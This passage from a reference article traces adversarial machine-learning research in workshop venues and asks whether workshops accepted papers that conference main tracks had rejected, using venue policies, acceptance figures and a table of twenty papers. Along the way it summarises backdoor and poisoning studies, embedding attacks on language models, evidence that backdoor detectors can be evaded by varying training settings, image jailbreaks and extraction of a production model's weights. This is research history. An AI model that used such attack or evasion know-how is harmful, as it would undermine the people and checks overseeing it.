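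Work on perception continued in 2024 and also had to adapt to new kinds of model. Two papers at that year's AdvML-Frontiers attacked programs that follow an object through a video. Older trackers listed candidate positions, and attacks disturbed that list. Newer trackers, built on transformers, the type of network used in language models, predict a single box, so there is no list to disturb. *Adversarial Bounding Boxes Generation (ABBG) Attack Against Visual Object Trackers* (Nokabadi et al., 2024) instead generates a list of boxes from the predicted one and computes the attacker's loss from those.

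The other paper, *TrackPGD*, by Nokabadi, Pequignot and colleagues, used the tracker's mask, which marks each pixel as object or background. It adapted an existing attack on image segmentation that was designed for many classes of roughly comparable size. A tracker has only two classes, and background usually fills most of the picture. Both papers' attacks assume that the attacker knows the model's weights, as most image attacks did in 2017.

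Doubts about how defences were tested also carried over from images to language models. Pintor and colleagues had shown in 2021 how a broken attack makes a weak image defence look strong. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, a paper at a NeurIPS 2023 workshop, warned of the same false sense of security in language models and demonstrated it on a recently proposed defence. It also recommended testing open models with an attack on embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for words inside the model. The attacker adjusts those numbers directly, without finding real words to match them. This allows a search through small, continuous changes, which had made images convenient to attack, but the attacker needs the model's weights.

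Yan and colleagues found a related fault in tests of backdoor detectors. The detectors did very well on standard benchmarks, where researchers had planted every backdoor using similar training settings. Backdoors became significantly harder to detect when the team trained the backdoored models more aggressively or more cautiously than usual. The high scores were therefore partly due to predictable test cases, and an attacker is free to choose other settings.

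## Did the workshops accept what the main tracks rejected?

The workshops accepted some papers that a main track had rejected, but the number can't be determined because only ICLR publishes all its rejections. In the cases that can be traced, the workshops more often accepted work that a conference or journal published later.

ICLR will announce the decisions for its 2027 meeting on 9 December 2026. It will then release every submission, including rejected and withdrawn ones, with its reviews and its authors' names. Authors who withdraw a paper after the deadline can't have it removed. The organisers say in a blog post on the 2027 rules that this has been the practice since ICLR began open reviewing.

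NeurIPS and ICML make a rejection public only if the authors agree. Under the 2026 handbook, NeurIPS gives them two weeks after the decision to opt in. ICML first offered to publish the reviews of rejected papers in 2025, and in 2026 it offered to publish the submitted papers as well. Few authors have much reason to publicize a rejection while submitting the paper elsewhere, so the rejections that become public are probably unrepresentative. For most of the years since 2017, outsiders can't trace papers along the most obvious route, from a NeurIPS rejection in September to a NeurIPS workshop in December.

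### What the workshops allowed

Organisers set their own rules on work that had appeared elsewhere or was under review.

| Workshop | Published work | Work under review elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2019 | Allowed if recent | Allowed |
| ICLR 2020 | Barred | No rule stated |
| ICLR 2021 | Barred | No rule stated |
| ICML 2022, AdvML-Frontiers | No rule stated | Allowed if the other venue agrees |
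| ICLR 2023, BANDS | Barred | Allowed |

None of these five calls for papers mentions earlier rejections. The three ICLR workshops barred papers that the same year's main conference had accepted. The 2020 workshop's deadline was 12 February, about eight weeks after ICLR announced its decisions, so papers submitted to ICLR that year could go to the workshop only if they had not been accepted. But the workshop was also open to papers never submitted to ICLR, and the rule doesn't show which kind the organisers received.

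The current rules of NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR allow main-track submissions of papers already presented at a workshop without proceedings. A team can therefore submit to a workshop first, to a workshop and a conference at the same time, or to a workshop after a conference rejection. Acceptance at a workshop therefore doesn't show whether a main track had rejected the paper.

Even a proven rejection would be weak evidence about the workshops, because rejection is so common. ICLR (2025) accepted 32% of its submissions that year. If every attempt had that chance of success, independent of the others, 68% of papers would fail the first time and 46% would fail twice. Many papers that conferences eventually publish were rejected at least once. To show that workshops were a refuge for rejected work, somebody would have to show that workshop papers had been rejected more often than similar papers that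 never went to a workshop.

### Twenty papers and where they ended up

The next table lists the final peer-reviewed venue of 20 workshop papers. Most were chosen because earlier sections describe them. The exceptions are *Sleeper Agent*, a backdoor attack by Hossein Souri and colleagues, and three papers from ICLR 2020: *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, *Black-Box Smoothing* and *On Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*. The sample is biased towards well-known papers, which are more likely than most to have been published at a prominent venue.

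The third column is based on the papers' own headings and on conference deadlines, not on a search of ICLR's review archive, so it may miss earlier rejections. A dash means it is unclear whether the paper had been rejected before. The table doesn't include reviewers' reasons.

| Paper | Workshop | Status elsewhere when the workshop met | Final venue |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | NIPS 2017 | – | *IEEE Access* (journal), 2019 |
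| Kolter and Wong | NIPS 2017 | – | ICML 2018 |
| Athalye and colleagues | NIPS 2017 | Under review at ICLR | ICML 2018 |
| Gowal and colleagues | NeurIPS 2018 | – | ICCV 2019 (computer vision) |
| Siva Kumar and colleagues, on law | NeurIPS 2018 | – | None |
| Koh and colleagues | ICML 2019 | – | *Machine Learning* (journal), 2022 |
| Gleave and colleagues | ICML 2019 | – | ICLR 2020 |
| TRADES | ICML 2019 | Accepted by ICML | ICML 2019 |
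| *Randomized Smoothing* | ICLR 2020 | Under review at ICML | ICML 2020 |
| *Black-Box Smoothing* | ICLR 2020 | – | NeurIPS 2020 |
| *On Pruning* | ICLR 2020 | – | NeurIPS 2020 |
| Albert and colleagues | ICLR 2020 | – | None |
| Pintor and colleagues | ICML 2021 | – | NeurIPS 2022 |
| Radiya-Dixit and Tramèr | ICML 2021 | – | ICLR 2022 |
| *Sleeper Agent* | ICML 2022 | Under review at NeurIPS | NeurIPS 2022 |
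| *Self-Destructing Models* | ICML 2022 | – | AIES 2023 (AI ethics) |
| Perez and Ribeiro | NeurIPS 2022 | – | None |
| Qi and colleagues | ICML 2023 | – | AAAI 2024 (general AI) |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ICML 2023 | – | SaTML 2024 (security of machine learning) |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | NeurIPS 2024 | Under review at ICLR | ICLR 2025 |

Eleven of the 20 papers ended up in the main track of ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS. Two went to journals, three to other AI conferences and one to SaTML, the conference that Nicolas Papernot helped found. None went to the older, general security conferences, although security researchers helped organise many of the workshops.

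Only the turtle paper shows signs of a main-track rejection. One version by Athalye and colleagues has the heading "Under review as a conference paper at ICLR 2018", but ICML published the paper that summer and gave it a talk. ICML doesn't take papers that another conference has accepted, so either ICLR declined this one or its authors withdrew it. The workshop met on 8 December 2017, before ICLR had announced its decisions, so its organisers weren't accepting a paper that ICLR had already rejected.

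A long gap before journal publication might mean that a paper was rejected without any public record. BadNets took about two years to reach a journal, and the poisoning study by Koh and colleagues took about three. But authors also use that time to do more work. The workshop version of BadNets, which won a prize in Long Beach, was four pages long. The journal's reviewers judged a version with much fuller tests on digits and road signs and a method for strengthening the backdoor.

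The 16 papers at the 2020 ICLR workshop help check the bias towards famous work, because they are everything that workshop accepted. At least six later appeared at a major conference. Five of those were at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, which is 31% of the 16, compared with 55% of the chosen sample. These figures are minimums, because papers often change title and later versions could have been missed. Only one of the six kept its title. *On Pruning Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* became *HYDRA*, for example, and *Black-Box Smoothing* became *Denoised Smoothing*.

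### ICLR's Workshop Track

ICLR's Workshop Track, run by the conference's own chairs, was the one official route from rejection to a workshop. It lasted until 2018, and separately organised one-day meetings replaced it in 2019. In the 2017 call for papers, *Conference Track*, the chairs said they would invite some rejected papers to the Workshop Track, choosing those that stood out for their originality. They wanted the track to favour work that was "highly innovative, but possibly not fully validated".

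ICLR had also invited declined papers in 2016, and did so again in 2018. Under the 2018 call for workshop papers, declined conference papers that were novel enough could get in without further review. Other authors could submit three-page abstracts on late developments, very novel ideas or positions, and reviewers would judge these abstracts lightly.

ICLR accepted 198 of 490 submissions in 2017, sent 47 to the Workshop Track and rejected 245, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2017 Venue Overview*, a tally based on the public reviewing site. Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2018 Venue Overview* lists 337 acceptances, 90 papers sent to the Workshop Track and 496 rejections. In both years, about one in six of the papers that the main conference declined went to the Workshop Track.

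The bibliography site dblp's *5th ICLR 2017* (2017) lists 111 papers in the 2017 workshop track, by this reference's count. The conference invited at most 47 of them (42%), and the others were submitted directly. The list doesn't separate the two groups, so a paper's presence in the track doesn't prove that the main conference rejected it.

The evidence is better for one well-known paper, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which examined whether adversarial examples survive being printed and photographed. One version is labelled as under review as an ICLR 2017 conference paper, and the final version is headed "Workshop track - ICLR 2017". The conference therefore considered the paper but did not publish it in the main track, and the Workshop Track took it. The most likely explanation is an invitation of the kind the chairs had announced.

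Kurakin and colleagues altered ImageNet pictures to fool the classifier Inception v3 and used an ordinary office printer to print them beside the originals. They photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light, without carefully controlling the angle or distance. A program then used QR codes in the corners of each page to crop out the pictures and ran them through the classifier.

"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" reports a "destruction rate", the share of successful attacks that fail once the altered picture has been printed and photographed. An attack is successful if the classifier gets the clean picture right and the altered one wrong, and it fails if the classifier gets the photograph right. If 80 altered pictures fooled the classifier on the computer and it recognised 20 of them in the photographs, the rate would be 25%.

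"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested 102 randomly chosen pictures for each attack and each size of change. It repeated the test with 102 pictures that an attacker might have picked, where the classifier was at least 80% confident both in its right answer on the original and in its wrong answer on the altered version. A large share of the altered pictures still fooled the classifier when photographed, although the attacks made no allowance for the camera.

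The paper fits the chairs' description of innovative work that was not fully validated. The researchers knew the classifier's weights, pointed the camera almost straight at the page and mostly tested a single model. They called the result a scientific observation and did not try to build the strongest possible attack. They also demonstrated an attack on a phone app without access to its model, but did not test this in detail.

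The paper also introduced the basic iterative method, which repeats small gradient steps within the limit ε. A version with a random starting point became the usual attack for adversarial training and for testing defences. The main track did not accept the paper, though it accepted another by the same three authors that year, on adversarial training with large data sets.

The Workshop Track included a considerable share of that year's work on attacks. By this reference's count, nine of its 111 titles concern adversarial examples or attacks. Krakovna's review of the 2017 conference described seven findings on security, four of which match titles in the Workshop Track: printed adversarial images, attacks on image segmentation, attacks on reinforcement learning, and a detector that looks for unusual variance.

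### Work that main tracks seldom took

Some kinds of work had little chance in a main track, whatever their quality. ICML requires claims to be "supported by reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and an essay on who is liable for a crashed drone has neither. This may be why two of the three papers in the table without a final venue are about law and politics. Those two may never have been submitted to a main track, so we can't assume that one rejected them. *Self-Destructing Models*, which had experiments as well as a policy argument, went to a conference on AI ethics.

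The organisers of the 2020 ICLR workshop invited two other kinds of paper that are hard to publish: position papers on controversial or neglected questions, and papers showing that a threat already known to academics worked on a product in use. The second kind may be very useful to the product's owner, but reviewers looking for new methods will find none in it.

Main tracks accept attacks on real products when the method is new. At ICML 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues won a best paper award for *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, which recovered the last layer of some of OpenAI's models through the company's public API. The harder case is a known attack applied to another system, and none of the 20 papers in the table is an example.

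The main tracks have published negative results too. In 2025, ICLR published the study in which Schaeffer and colleagues mostly failed to make image jailbreaks transfer. For 2026, NeurIPS let authors label a submission "Negative Results", or "Concept & Feasibility" for a risky idea with early evidence. Reviewers get separate guidance for each label. This may stop them from marking a paper down merely because its method failed, but NeurIPS warns that it expects the bar for both to be high.

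Very short papers, by contrast, now belong more clearly in workshops than they did in 2017. AdvML-Frontiers opened its two-page Blue Sky track in 2022, and ICLR started its own Tiny Papers track in 2023. By 2025 ICLR had moved Tiny Papers into the workshops, and for 2026 it required workshop proposals to support such a track.

### Position-paper tracks

In 2024, ICML began accepting position papers for its proceedings through a separate track with its own call and reviewing. One of the first accepted, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argued that AI companies should promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and his co-authors had examined the legal risks of such research in 2020, after presenting an earlier paper on law at a workshop.

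NeurIPS followed in 2025 with a far more selective track. It received nearly 700 position papers and accepted 40 of the 496 it considered after withdrawals and first checks, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted 25%. The chairs had planned to give each accepted paper more attention, with new forms of presentation and help in reaching the public. Authors complained that accepting so few papers made the track exclusive and narrowed the range of views, and the chairs agreed that future tracks should aim to accept more.

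The chairs also favoured broad subjects, and turned away some papers of high technical merit because their subjects needed specialised knowledge, which might have limited the discussion. A paper arguing about how to test backdoor detectors could easily be rejected for that reason, though everyone at a workshop on backdoors would be able to follow it.

The track also ran short of reviewers and missed its timetable, and the chairs advised authors to prepare their papers for other conferences before they had a decision. The chairs had also replaced the usual replies to reviewers with a survey of authors, partly because they feared authors would bully reviewers.

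The new tracks have therefore taken over part of the workshops' role, mainly for fully developed arguments of wide interest. Workshops still suit specialised or unfinished arguments much better. AdvML-Frontiers was still inviting position papers in 2024, the year ICML's track began, and people who presented an argument there could present it again at a conference.
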